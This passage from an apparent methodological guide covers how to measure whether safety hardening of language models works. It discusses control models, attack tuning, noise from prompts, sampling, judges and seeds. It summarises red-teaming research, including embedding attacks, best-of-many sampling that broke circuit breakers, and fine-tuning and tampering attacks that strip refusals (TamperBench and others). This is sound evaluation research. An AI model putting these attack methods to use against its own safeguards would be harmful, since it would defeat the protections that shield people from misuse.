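When no closely related model is available, researchers sometimes compare a hardened model with a previous-generation model or a competitor's model. The two models may then differ in architecture, pretraining data, size and ability, and it is unclear whether these differences make the hardening look more or less effective than it is.

A researcher who used Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat as the control for R2D2 could report that the defense had made the model much safer or slightly less safe, depending on the attacks. GCG attacks succeeded 5.9% of the time against R2D2, which had been trained against GCG, and 31.8% of the time against Llama 2 7B Chat. Averaged over a larger set of attacks, however, Llama 2 7B Chat was slightly more robust.

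Developers can strengthen this kind of comparison by adding a smaller, controlled one. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) uses two pairs of models to compare OpenAI's older method of training models to refuse with a newer one that trains them to give the most helpful answer they safely can.

| | Controlled pair | Production pair |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Two versions of a model similar to o4-mini | o3 and GPT-5 Thinking |
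| Architecture and pretraining | The same | Different |
| Rest of post-training | The same | Different |
| Safety training | Refusal in one, safe completion in the other | Refusal in o3, safe completion in GPT-5 Thinking |

The patterns were generally similar in the controlled pair and the production pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. The controlled pair is evidence that safe-completion training can cause the pattern. The production pair shows that the pattern also appears in models people use. GPT-5 Thinking's greater ability and different data may have contributed, so the size of the difference between the two production models is not an estimate of the effect of safe-completion training.

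### How much can several siblings establish?

A researcher without the parent can test several siblings and see how much the answer changes. In an invented example, attacks succeed 12% of the time against a hardened model and 28%, 35% and 47% against three siblings. If the parent's rate was somewhere between 28% and 47%, then the effect of hardening was between

12 − 28 = −16 points

12 − 47 = −35 points

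The researcher can conclude that attack success fell by at least 16 points, but can't say whether the drop was closer to 16 or 35. Averaging the siblings would give a drop of about 25 points, but this doesn't narrow the range, because there is no reason to expect the parent to be near the average.

If the hardened model's rate were 33% instead, comparisons with the same siblings would range from a 14-point improvement to a 5-point deterioration, so the researcher couldn't tell whether the defense had helped.

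The estimated reduction of 16 to 35 points assumes that the parent's attack success rate falls within the range of its siblings' rates. If the parent's rate was 18%, hardening lowered attack success by only 6 points.

With three siblings the assumption is weaker than it looks. Suppose the parent is no different in kind from the siblings, so that all four models are equally likely to have the lowest rate, and likewise the highest. The parent then has a one-in-four chance of being below all the siblings and a one-in-four chance of being above them. In general, with n siblings,

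chance that the parent lies outside their range = 2 / (n + 1)

With three siblings, there is a 50% chance that the parent's attack success rate falls outside their range. Reducing that chance to 10% takes 19 siblings. The claim that attack success fell by at least 16 points would be wrong only if the parent's rate were below the whole range, which has a 25% chance with three siblings.

Real siblings may also share a bias. We can check this with Han and Takahashi's results because the parent in their study is available. The table shows six public models fine-tuned from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. If someone had hardened that model and then lost it, these six would be candidates for the control. Each figure is the substitution gap, the parent's score minus the candidate's, in points. Higher scores are better on all four measures, so a positive gap means the defense would look better against the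 candidate than against the parent.

| Candidate control | Resisting misuse | Resisting cyber misuse | Accepting harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APIGen-FC-v0.1 | +1.1 | +4.9 | +0.9 | +8.7 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | +5.7 | −4.3 | +1.7 | +12.0 |
| Abliterated | +1.9 | −0.7 | +2.0 | +1.9 |
| code-instruct | +3.1 | +2.1 | −12.6 | +12.4 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | −6.2 | −11.6 | +0.5 | +5.4 |
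| CyberXP_Agent | +2.0 | −16.2 | −10.3 | +9.9 |

On the first three measures, the parent scored within the candidates' range. But that range was about 12 points on resisting misuse and 21 on resisting cyber misuse, so a defense with a smaller effect could go undetected.

The assumption fails for general ability. All six candidates scored below the parent, probably because each had been fine-tuned for something narrower. Using any of them as the control would therefore hide some of the damage a defense does. If code-instruct were the control, a defense that lowered general ability by 10 points would appear to have raised it by 2.4. Averaging the six wouldn't help, because all of their scores are too low.

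A researcher can reduce this risk by choosing siblings with different purposes and developers, and by identifying what they all share that the parent lacked, which here is a further round of fine-tuning.

### How close does a substitute have to be?

Measuring how much a poor substitute distorts a comparison requires an experiment that also includes the ideal control. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment on OLMo 2 1B. It tested whether one can tell which documents a model was trained on. This problem is similar to evaluating a defense because both involve comparing a model with an estimate of what it would have been without a particular piece of training.

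Researchers repeated the final 50 billion tokens of the model's pretraining, starting from a checkpoint that the Allen Institute for AI had released. They first assembled 7,814 pairs of documents, each matched for source, length and how hard the text was for the model to predict. A coin flip decided which document of each pair went into the training data. The inserted documents replaced about 0.1% of the tokens. The institute's own run had otherwise used the same data in the same order, so its model served as an exact counterfactual, trained without the inserted documents.

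To score a document, Banaei and colleagues calculated how probable the trained model found its text and subtracted the same quantity for a reference model:

score = average log-probability per token (trained model) − average log-probability per token (reference)

A high score suggests that the document was in the training data. Three reference models were tried on 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document was new to the model and appeared once.

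| Reference model | AUC | Pairs needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Published checkpoint from before the final stage | 0.603 | 87 |
| Retrained model with the same data in a different order | 0.745 | 14 |
| Exact counterfactual | 0.767 | 13 |

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen document from the training data scores higher than a randomly chosen one from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. Without a reference model, the AUC was 0.519, hardly better than guessing. The AUC was 0.767 with the exact counterfactual and 0.745 with the retrained reference, so the retrained reference gave about 92% of the exact counterfactual's improvement over guessing. The published checkpoint gave about 39%.

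Power is the chance that a test will detect an effect that is really there. The last column gives the number of matched pairs needed to detect, four times out of five, that the model had trained on a collection of documents, using a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. It follows approximately from

pairs needed ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² / d²

where d is the average difference in score within a pair divided by the standard deviation of those differences. The two constants come from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 80% power. With the exact counterfactual, d was 0.71. It was 0.68 with the retrained reference and only 0.27 with the published checkpoint. Because d is squared, a reference that makes the signal less than half as clear requires more than six times as many pairs.

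The published parent checkpoint was the weakest baseline here. The final training stage started from it, but it had seen none of that stage's 50 billion tokens, so the inserted documents account for only a tiny part of the difference between it and the final model. The retrained model went through almost the same training as the final model and was nearly as good a baseline as the exact counterfactual. To isolate the effect of particular content, a model with similar training can be a better baseline than the parent checkpoint.

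The retrained figure is an upper bound on what an outsider could achieve. Banaei and colleagues used another of the institute's own runs, which had exactly the same training data. An outsider would have to reconstruct the data from a published description and would probably get some of it wrong, which would make the reference less similar. The result shows that a different data order does little harm, but not how much harm different data would do, and for most hardened models the data is the part that outsiders can't get.

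The study also shows why testing more documents doesn't correct for a poor comparison. Scores rose by 0.042 per token for scientific papers that were never in the training data, because the model had trained on similar papers. That rise was larger than the 0.023 from training on a particular paper. When the researchers compared 13 unseen papers with unseen posts from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. Adding documents makes this error more likely, because the difference between papers and posts is systematic.

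A substitution gap, the difference between the substitute and the parent, behaves the same way. Testing 10,000 attacks instead of 100 estimates the difference between the hardened model and the substitute more precisely, but does not shrink the substitution gap. Banaei and colleagues could remove most of their error because every inserted document had a matched partner from the same source. A researcher testing a defense seldom has an equivalent, such as a set of similar attacks that the defense is known not to affect.

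The exact numbers shouldn't be applied to defenses, because they come from one small model and measure the probability of text, not the success of attacks. Banaei and colleagues did use one lesson in their later experiments, which tested whether post-training erases the evidence. They post-trained the control again themselves, even though the institute had already published an instruction-tuned version, so that both models would go through the same process.

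### What a nearby baseline can support

A nearby baseline is enough for ranking available models. A company choosing between R2D2, Zephyr and Llama 2 can test all three without knowing where any of them came from. The ranking applies only to the attacks and packaging in the test, as the change in R2D2's rank relative to Llama 2 shows. Chen and colleagues call their own comparisons of Meta-SecAlign with commercial models "non-apples-to-apples", but a buyer could still use them to choose a product.

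A large gap between the hardened model and each of several baselines can also support the claim that the defense helped. If attacks succeed 2% of the time against the hardened model and 28% to 47% of the time against six varied siblings, the parent would have to be very unusual for the defense to have done nothing. The siblings need to come from different developers or training methods for this to be strong evidence, because six versions of one fine-tuned model are closer to one baseline than to six.

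The same evidence gives at best a range for the size of the effect, and that range depends on the assumption about where the parent lies. It can't establish the cause either, because even a comparison with the parent doesn't separate the effect of the defensive content from that of the rest of the training.

Researchers can prevent much of the confusion by describing the control accurately. "R2D2 lowered Zephyr's attack success rate" wrongly implies that someone applied R2D2 training to Zephyr. "Attacks succeeded less often against R2D2 than against Zephyr, another model made from Mistral 7B" is accurate and makes clear that the two models' post-training differed.

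## Testing both models with attacks that work

An undefended model helps measure a defense's effect, and it also shows whether the attack works at all. An attack may fail against a hardened model because the defense is good, but it may also fail because it has a bug, too little computing time or badly chosen settings. Running the same attack on an undefended model helps distinguish these cases. A nearby baseline can often serve this purpose as well as the parent.

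| Undefended model | Hardened model | What the researcher can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds | Attack fails | The hardened model resists this version of the attack |
| Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds | The defense doesn't stop this attack |
| Attack fails | Attack fails | Nothing yet about the defense |
| Attack fails | Attack succeeds | Hardening may have created a weakness |

When an attack fails on both models, the researcher should try it on a third model that it has worked on before. If it succeeds there, the undefended model was already resistant, and this attack can't show what the defense adds. If it fails again, the attack is probably broken.

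An attack may also succeed against only the hardened model. The defense may be the cause, because a defense against one risk can increase another. For example, a privacy defense made Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct refuse fewer harmful requests. But if the researcher developed the attack on the hardened model, its failure on the undefended model is weak evidence that the undefended model is safer.

In practice, attack results are success rates, so researchers should decide in advance how often an attack has to succeed on the undefended model to count as working.

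### The re-test of circuit breakers

An attack can work well on the parent and still be too weak to test the hardened model. Zou and colleagues' evaluation of circuit breakers included an attack on embeddings, the lists of numbers a model converts words into. The attack adjusts these numbers directly, so it isn't restricted to real words, but it requires access to the weights. It succeeded on most requests to the parents but few to the hardened models.

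Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, doubted this result because earlier work in other fields suggested that attacks with so much freedom should always succeed. They changed how the attack searched and where it started. They then checked up to 20 responses per request and counted the attack as successful if any was harmful.

| | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
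|---|---|---|
| Parent, original attack | 92.1% | 80.4% |
| Hardened, original attack | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| Hardened, better search and start | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| Hardened, with several responses as well | 100% | 100% |

The original attack would have passed any reasonable check that it worked on the parent models. Yet the gaps of 76 and 71 points between parent and hardened model did not predict the results of a slightly better attack, which Schwinn and Geisler say they did not tune.

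The new attack succeeded every time on three models without circuit breakers, but neither parent was among them. This omission hardly matters for the last row of the table, because no parent can score above 100%, so the hardened models can't have had an advantage on that measure. It matters a great deal for the row above. If the parents had scored 95% under the same attack, circuit breakers would still have lowered the score by about 40 points.

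Two models can also both score close to 100% when one takes much more effort to attack. If each of a model's responses had an independent 30% chance of being harmful, at least one of 20 responses would be harmful more than 99.9% of the time (1 − 0.7²⁰). A model with a 90% chance per response would get practically the same score. Reporting how many responses it took to get a harmful one from each model would show the difference.

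The re-test covers only one attack, which Schwinn and Geisler call unrealistically strong for models whose weights are private. They recommend it mainly as a sanity check. A defense that appears to withstand an attack with almost no constraints is more likely to have been tested with a poor version of the attack than to be robust.

### Same settings or best settings?

Most attacks have settings, such as how long to search or, if the attacker retrains the model, how large a step to take at each update. Researchers can use the same settings on both models or look for the best settings for each. The choice can change the result completely, as in this invented example of attack success rates.

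| Settings | Parent | Hardened model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| B | 60% | 35% | 25 points |
| C | 50% | 70% | −20 points |
| Best for each model | 80% | 70% | 10 points |

The argument for equal settings is that only the model changes, so a difference in the results can't come from the researcher trying harder on one side. Using equal settings also takes little work. It measures how the defense affects a particular attack, which is what matters if most attackers will reuse a published method without adapting it.

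The trouble is that somebody has to choose the settings, and researchers often take them from earlier work on undefended models. Suppose the shared settings, s\*, are the best ones for the parent. Then

max over s of A(hardened, s) ≥ A(hardened, s\*)

where A is the attack success rate. Tuning the attack to the hardened model can only raise that model's rate, so the tuned gap can't be larger than the equal-settings gap. Settings taken from the parent therefore tend to flatter the defense. Settings developed on the hardened model have the opposite bias.

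Tuning the attack separately for each model instead measures how much protection remains against an attacker who adapts. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can try dozens of settings and keep the best, so this is the better rule for open-weight models. Such tuning also explains why Meta-SecAlign looked weaker against an adaptive attack than against fixed injections. The comparison is fair only if both models get the same search effort. Running forty trials on the hardened model and four on its parent would make the defense look worse than it is.

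### TamperBench: a search for each model

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) applies separate tuning to tampering attacks, which change an open model's weights or internal activity to remove its refusals. It tests 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters, including undefended models and five published hardened versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

The nine attacks include both accidental and malicious ways of weakening a model's defenses. Two fine-tune the model on harmless text, as an ordinary developer might. Three fine-tune it on harmful answers. One of these changes all the weights, another trains a small add-on, and the third uses French text. Another three combine harmful answers with jailbreak phrasing. The last alters the model's embeddings while it runs, without changing the weights.

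A program tried 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of a model and a fine-tuning attack. The embedding attack ran with fixed settings because each run took seven or eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning run. A judge model scored the answers with StrongREJECT, a scale from 0 to 1 based on whether the tested model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was.

The program kept the most harmful result among those where the model lost no more than 10% of its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning. Without this limit, the search could select an attack that severely damages the model's abilities. When only harmfulness counted, Qwen3-8B fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro. A model that damaged may agree to every request but be of little use to a criminal.

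The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached worst-case scores of 0.86 to 0.90, so the attacks worked. Most of the hardened models did about as badly. One hardened with CRL scored 0.87 in the worst case, compared with 0.88 for undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct. CRL did help against the accidental attacks, lowering the average score from 0.35 to 0.26. The best worst-case result came from TAR, which simulates tampering during training and lowered the score by 0.12.

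Hossain and colleagues also wrote or adapted code for seven defenses and applied them to three models. As with attacks, a re-implemented defense may fail because the method is bad or because the new code is wrong, so they first checked that each defense had some effect.

Booster trains a model so that a step of harmful fine-tuning achieves less. In one test, Llama-2-7B and a hardened copy were fine-tuned on harmful data. The parent scored 0.18 and the hardened copy 0.03, a reduction of more than 80%. This is reasonable evidence that the code has an effect, but the attack barely worked even on the undefended parent. The main experiments used other models and the full search, and there the Booster-hardened versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B both scored within 0.04 of the undefended average.

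The check was inconclusive for RSN-Tune, a defense meant to preserve refusals during harmless fine-tuning. Neither the new code nor the original developers' code showed a benefit. This makes an error in the new code less likely, but doesn't explain why the method failed to help.

A further experiment shows how much a defense's apparent success depends on the attack's strength. The researchers limited an attack to 64 training steps and made only 2% of its data harmful. They tuned this weaker attack on the undefended model, tuned the defense against it, and then searched again for the best attack on the hardened model. Booster cut the score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, every defended model in the experiment scored at least 0.82. Booster may therefore help a company that lets customers fine-tune its model and can limit the training, but it offers little protection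 against someone who has the weights.

### The same attack for longer

An attacker who has a model's weights can always train it for longer. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested how additional training changes the gap between hardened and undefended models. They applied six defenses to four chat models, then fine-tuned every hardened model and the original chat models on the same 9,000 harmful examples, going through the examples three times in each run. They repeated the runs at three learning rates, which set the size of each update, and measured harmfulness and capability at 21 points during training.

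StrongREJECT scores rose in all 72 runs on hardened models, by 0.372 on average. This alone is limited evidence that the defenses failed, because a useful defense might slow the rise without stopping it, and the smallest rise was only 0.022. The hardened models therefore need to be compared with undefended ones. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the highest learning rate, almost no gap remained between them. The six hardened models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model finished at 0.528.

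These scores shouldn't be compared with TamperBench's higher ones, because the two studies used different prompts and judges. Switching judges alone lowered TamperBench's average for undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.85 to 0.76.

Other models showed different patterns:

- Vaccine, a defense that trains refusals while disturbing the model's internal activity, went from 0.013 to 0.393 on Llama 2 at the highest learning rate. The attacked model's capability score rose from 0.451 to 0.537, so the attacker lost nothing.
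- VAA, which concentrates on the safety examples a model forgets most easily, held out on Zephyr. Its harmfulness never exceeded 0.069 at any learning rate.
- The same defense on Qwen3-8B let harmfulness reach 0.363 before it fell back to 0.241, while capability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255. The attacker got a more harmful model but a much less able one.

VAA's success on Zephyr is the most interesting exception, but attacking both models with the same settings doesn't settle whether VAA would withstand other attacks. The attack tried only three learning rates, with one dataset and one training objective. Running a search like Hossain and colleagues' on VAA would be a good next test, since their suite doesn't include it.

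Zloczower and colleagues rightly limit their comparison to "these particular instantiations of each defense". They adapted one method, designed to erase biological knowledge, to teach refusals instead. They tuned four of the defenses before the attack but used the last available checkpoint for the other two. The hardened models also started with different levels of capability, and each run used a single random seed. A more skillful implementation of Vaccine or Booster might produce a more durable model.

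The curves also don't show the least training an attacker needs. The learning rate rises gradually over the first 337 of 3,375 steps, so the early measurements come from the start of a long attack, when the rate is still low. An attacker planning a short run would use a different schedule and might do more damage in the same number of steps.

Even so, measuring throughout the attack is better than choosing one stopping point. Zloczower and colleagues took this idea from Carlini and colleagues, who advised in 2019 that researchers testing machine learning defenses should plot attack success against the attacker's effort and check that doubling the effort doesn't increase success. If the hardened model's curve is still climbing when the experiment ends, the final gap between the models depends partly on where the researcher stopped.

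### If only the worst case matters, why test the parent?

An attacker chooses a method after seeing the model, so one could argue that a defense should be judged by its worst result. On this view, the parent's score is irrelevant once the researcher knows that the attack works. A worst-case score of 0.76 is too high for a dangerous model, whether its parent scored 0.88 or 0.80.

This seems right for deciding whether to release a model. Deciding whether the defense was worth applying also requires knowing how much performance the model lost compared with the undefended one. TAR reduced the worst-case score by 0.12, but before any attack the hardened model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. The test offers up to ten answers per question, so 18% isn't far above guessing. Some of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, but when a judge model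 graded the content instead, the score rose only to 24%.

The control also shows that TAR offers some protection against attackers who don't find the best method, which its worst-case score doesn't reflect. When scored by a second judge, the hardened model averaged 0.41 across the malicious attacks, compared with 0.76 for the undefended one.

A model can score lower on harmfulness because it is less capable. After malicious tampering, the pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters refused about equally often (12% and 10%), but the larger model scored 0.84 and the smaller one 0.76 because the larger model's answers were more specific and convincing. A defense that damages a model's abilities could therefore lower its score without making it more resistant to attack. Refusal rates help distinguish lost ability from resistance. The attacked TAR model refused 38% of the time, compared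 with 10% for its undefended counterpart, so at least part of its lower score reflects resistance.

Measuring how much ability a model loses under a defense doesn't always show which part of the defense caused the loss. Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell to 8% on MMLU-Pro after training with CTRL, a defense that rewrites training data into safer forms. When Hossain and colleagues trained the model on the same mixture of data without the rewriting, it did no better. The rewriting was therefore probably not the cause, and a developer might recover the lost ability by changing the data or the training settings.

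### How much room the parent leaves

The parent's score also limits how large an improvement can be, as it did for AutoDAN on Llama. This limit is called headroom. Attack success halves whether it falls from 90% to 45% or from 10% to 5%, but the first fall is nine times as large in percentage points.

Vega and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested circuit breakers with small random changes to harmful prompts, such as altered characters. The defense improved Mistral 7B much more than Llama 3 8B. They suggest this is probably because Mistral had more room to improve. With unaltered prompts, the undefended Mistral complied with 65.3% of requests and the undefended Llama with 23.6%.

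Their figures support that explanation. With the random changes, the average success rate was about 84% on undefended Mistral and 31% on undefended Llama. Circuit breakers lowered Mistral's rate by about 56 points. A perfect defense could have lowered Llama's by only 31 points, so the larger drop on Mistral doesn't show that circuit breakers work better on that model.

Which measure to prefer depends on the attacker. If 1,000 people each try once, the fall from 90% to 45% prevents 450 successes and the fall from 10% to 5% prevents 50. For one person who keeps trying, the order reverses. If attempts are independent, the average number needed is 1 divided by the success rate:

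from 90% to 45%: 1.1 attempts → 2.2 attempts

from 10% to 5%: 10 attempts → 20 attempts

The smaller fall in points costs this attacker ten more attempts, and the larger one costs about one.

If the parent model already resists an attack, a stronger attack gives the defense more room to show an effect. But if the attack is so strong that both models fail every time, they look the same. Attacks that often but not always succeed on the parent can reveal both improvement and deterioration, and testing at several strengths makes such attacks easier to find.

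## How much of the difference is noise

Even with a good control and an attack of the right strength, repeating the experiment will give a somewhat different result. The variation has four sources, and adding prompts reduces only some of it.

| Source of variation | What could change on a repeat | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | A new set of similar prompts may be easier or harder | More prompts, and the same prompts for both models |
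| Sampled outputs | The model may answer the same prompt differently | More responses per prompt, or more prompts |
| Judge and benchmark | Another judge or collection of prompts may favor the other model | Several judges and benchmarks, and checks by people |
| Training run | The same recipe may produce a stronger or weaker hardened model | More training runs |

Adding prompts doesn't correct for a judge that scores one model too harshly, or for a benchmark (a standard collection of test prompts) that leaves out the requests on which the models differ. It also can't show how the hardened model would have turned out if the developers had repeated the training.

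### Comparing the models prompt by prompt

Public safety datasets commonly contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) calculate that if an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on similar prompts runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. They accept that a small dataset is enough when a defense has a large effect, but many comparisons involve smaller effects.

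Testing the hardened and undefended models on the same prompts can measure the difference between them more precisely than their separate confidence intervals suggest. Some prompts get a harmful answer from almost any model and others from almost none. Comparing the results prompt by prompt removes much of this variation from the difference.

In an invented example, a researcher tries 200 prompts on a hardened model and its parent, with one response to each.

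| | Succeeds against the hardened model | Fails against the hardened model |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds against the parent | 18 | 42 |
| Fails against the parent | 6 | 134 |

Attack success is 30% for the parent (60 of 200) and 12% for the hardened model (24 of 200). Let n be the number of prompts, b the number that succeed only against the parent and c the number that succeed only against the hardened model. Then

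difference = (b − c) / n = (42 − 6) / 200 = 18 points

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √(48 − 6.48) / 200 ≈ 3.2 points

The 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 12 to 24 points. If the researcher ignored the pairing, the standard error would be

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 200 + 0.12 × 0.88 / 200) ≈ 4.0 points

and it would take about 300 prompts per model to get back to 3.2. Pairing requires no extra testing, but readers can do the calculation only if the researcher publishes the result for each prompt. The two totals, 60 and 24, don't reveal how many prompts succeeded against both models.

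The interval of 12 to 24 points applies to these two checkpoints, on prompts like these, with this judge. It doesn't apply to the hardening method in general, because another training run could produce a hardened model with a different success rate.

### Sampled outputs

An attack can fail on one try and succeed on the next. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Larsen ran each prompt five times at each of four temperatures, with a different random seed (a number that fixes a program's random choices) each time. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is, and at 0 the model always picks the most probable word.

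A judge model labeled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Larsen counted a prompt as flipped if its five labels were not all the same. Averaged over the four models, 7.8% of prompts flipped at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.

Flips shouldn't happen at temperature 0, but Larsen found two reasons why they did. First, the models didn't always give the same response to the same prompt, probably because of tiny numerical differences in the computation. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical responses to 73.4% of the prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B to 17.6%. Second, the judge sometimes gave different labels to identical text. This happened for 9 of the 154 prompts with identical Qwen responses and 1 of the 643 with identical Llama responses.

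A flip rate of 19.4% doesn't mean that a measured attack success rate is off by 19 points, because changes in opposite directions mostly cancel. Suppose 40 of 200 prompts are coin tosses and the other 160 always give the same result. Between repeats, the success rate would vary with a standard deviation of

√(40 × 0.25) / 200 ≈ 1.6 points

Ten responses per prompt would reduce this to 0.5 points. The flip rate also depends on the number of tries. If every response had a 5% chance of getting an unusual label, about 23% of prompts would flip within five tries.

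Results for individual prompts are less reliable than the average. At temperature 1, a single response from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority label of all five responses for 90.3% of prompts. In the invented example, the models may therefore have disagreed on some of the 48 prompts only by chance. The standard error accounts for this, but the six attacks that worked only against the hardened model don't establish that the defense created six weaknesses. Running those six prompts several more times on each model would show which weaknesses are real.

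Testing at temperature 0 reduces this noise, but Beyer and colleagues point out that chatbots normally sample their words, and that a model that looks robust at temperature 0 may still give harmful answers in use. Sampling several responses per prompt at the temperature users will have is better. The hardened model may need more samples than its parent. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, ran the same test five times on each of several models and found that scores generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals.

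With several responses per prompt, the paired analysis uses the difference in success rate on each prompt:

standard error = (standard deviation of the n differences) / √n

Responses to the same prompt tend to be alike, so treating ten responses to each of 200 prompts as 2,000 independent results usually makes the confidence interval too narrow.

### When people write the attacks

Attacks by the same person also tend to be alike. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), 324 crowdworkers tried to make Anthropic's AI assistants say harmful things. The control was a plain language model with a single example conversation in its prompt, and the other assistants had various safety measures. About 80% of the 38,961 attacks came from about 50 workers, and some workers were much more effective than others. If the best attackers had by chance spent most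 of their time on one assistant, it would have looked less safe than it was.

Ganguli and colleagues used a mixed-effects model to estimate each worker's skill. In outline, such a model treats the result of an attack as a sum:

result = effect of the assistant + skill of the attacker + remaining variation

It estimates the attackers' skills and the assistants' effects together. It also pulls the estimate for someone with only a few attacks toward the average, since a few successes may be luck. Adjusting for skill and for the most prolific workers barely changed the main results. This is reassuring but not very surprising, because the researchers assigned workers to assistants at random. The adjustment matters more when attackers can choose which model to attack, or when only a few people take part.

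Ganguli and colleagues also asked three reviewers to rate 1,000 of the attacks. Agreement among the reviewers and the original attackers was 0.32, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the five-point ratings were reduced to success or failure. Human labels are therefore a noisy standard for checking a judge model, and several people should label each response.

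### Judges and benchmarks

A judge's random mistakes average out over many prompts, but a tendency to favor one model does not. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on 5.3 million responses from 25 models. One judge consistently reported higher attack success, by up to 24 points depending on the model. The gap varied even among four models derived from Mistral 7B, two of which were hardened with circuit breakers and R2D2. With millions of responses, chance can't explain much of this. Switching judges could therefore change the measured benefit of a defense even if the models stayed the same.

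A biased judge can also make a difference look statistically significant when it isn't. Beyer and colleagues reanalyzed a published comparison of OpenAI's o1 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests, estimating the counts from a chart. According to the automated judge, o1 responded safely to 87.5% of requests and Claude to 78.9%, a difference with a p-value of about 0.004. With human labels, the rates were 92% and 90%, and the p-value was 0.38. The judge had underestimated Claude's rate of safe responses by 11 points and o1's by 4.5.

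One recommendation is to check about 100 responses by hand for each new attack or defense. In a before-and-after comparison, the researcher should check responses from both models. Checking 100 from each will reveal a badly broken judge but could easily miss a bias like the one against Claude. With error rates of 11% and 4.5%, the difference is only 6.5 points, and its standard error is nearly 4 points.

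Responses that make little sense are often the hardest to judge. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models on five harmless datasets, including ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. After training on ARC, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters often answered even harmful requests with a single letter. Meta's judge model, LlamaGuard, marked many of these letters as unsafe.

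A judge that misclassifies stray letters as harmful can distort the measured effect of a defense. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA, which adjusts a fine-tuned add-on to preserve the model's earlier safety training. LlamaGuard marked 27.0% of responses as harmful for the original Qwen model, 48.7% after ordinary fine-tuning on ARC and 5.8% with SafeLoRA. But SafeLoRA also made the answers more coherent, so part of the 43-point improvement over ordinary fine-tuning may have come from LlamaGuard misclassifying fewer stray letters.

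To catch such cases, Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under another language model. High perplexity is a reason to read the responses. Perplexity would miss some problems, such as the fluent extra turns that raised the circuit-breakers checkpoint's scores.

Two judges can also disagree because they measure different things. The judge supplied with SORRY-Bench, a collection of 440 unsafe requests, measures whether the model complied, while LlamaGuard measures whether the response is harmful. As training on a set of general instructions continued, the smallest Llama model in the study became less harmful according to LlamaGuard but more compliant according to the SORRY-Bench judge. Both judges may have been right, because a model can comply harmlessly, for instance by giving general information with a warning.

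The choice of benchmark can reverse a result even when the judge stays the same. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the GSM8K math problems and used LlamaGuard to score its answers. By the end of training, the model gave harmful answers much less often than the original model on SORRY-Bench, but more often on BeaverTails-Intent, a set of 500 requests chosen for their clearly harmful intent.

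Meng and colleagues trained their matched controls on the same math problems. Such training can make a model safer on one benchmark and less safe on another, and the effect that remains after subtracting it can also depend on the benchmark. Researchers should therefore report results for each benchmark separately. An average of SORRY-Bench and BeaverTails-Intent could show almost no change even if safety improved on one and worsened on the other.

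### Training runs

Training also involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples and the starting values of an add-on. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) compares its defense, BECON, with an earlier one, RepNoise. Both are meant to make a model harder to fine-tune for harmful purposes. BECON does this partly by flattening the training loss on harmful examples around the released weights, so that each step of an attack achieves less.

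Nguyen and colleagues attacked hardened versions of Llama-2-7B by fine-tuning them on harmful examples. The harmful score is the percentage of 699 malicious questions that the attacked model answered harmfully, so lower is better. With one seed, RepNoise did much better than BECON in two of the attack settings. The researchers then repeated those two settings with two more seeds.

| Seed | RepNoise, 20 epochs | BECON, 20 epochs | RepNoise, learning rate 0.00005 | BECON, learning rate 0.00005 |
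|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15.74 | 27.47 | 9.63 | 34.33 |
| Second | 44.35 | 24.61 | 46.21 | 33.05 |
| Third | 36.91 | 24.57 | 42.20 | 32.90 |
| Mean ± standard deviation | 32.33 ± 14.84 | 25.55 ± 1.66 | 32.68 ± 20.06 | 33.43 ± 0.79 |

At 20 epochs (passes through the training examples), RepNoise was 12 points better than BECON on the first seed but 7 points worse on average. At the higher learning rate, its 25-point lead shrank to less than a point.

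Three seeds still aren't enough to show which defense is better on average. The standard error of the difference at 20 epochs is

√(14.84² / 3 + 1.66² / 3) ≈ 8.6 points

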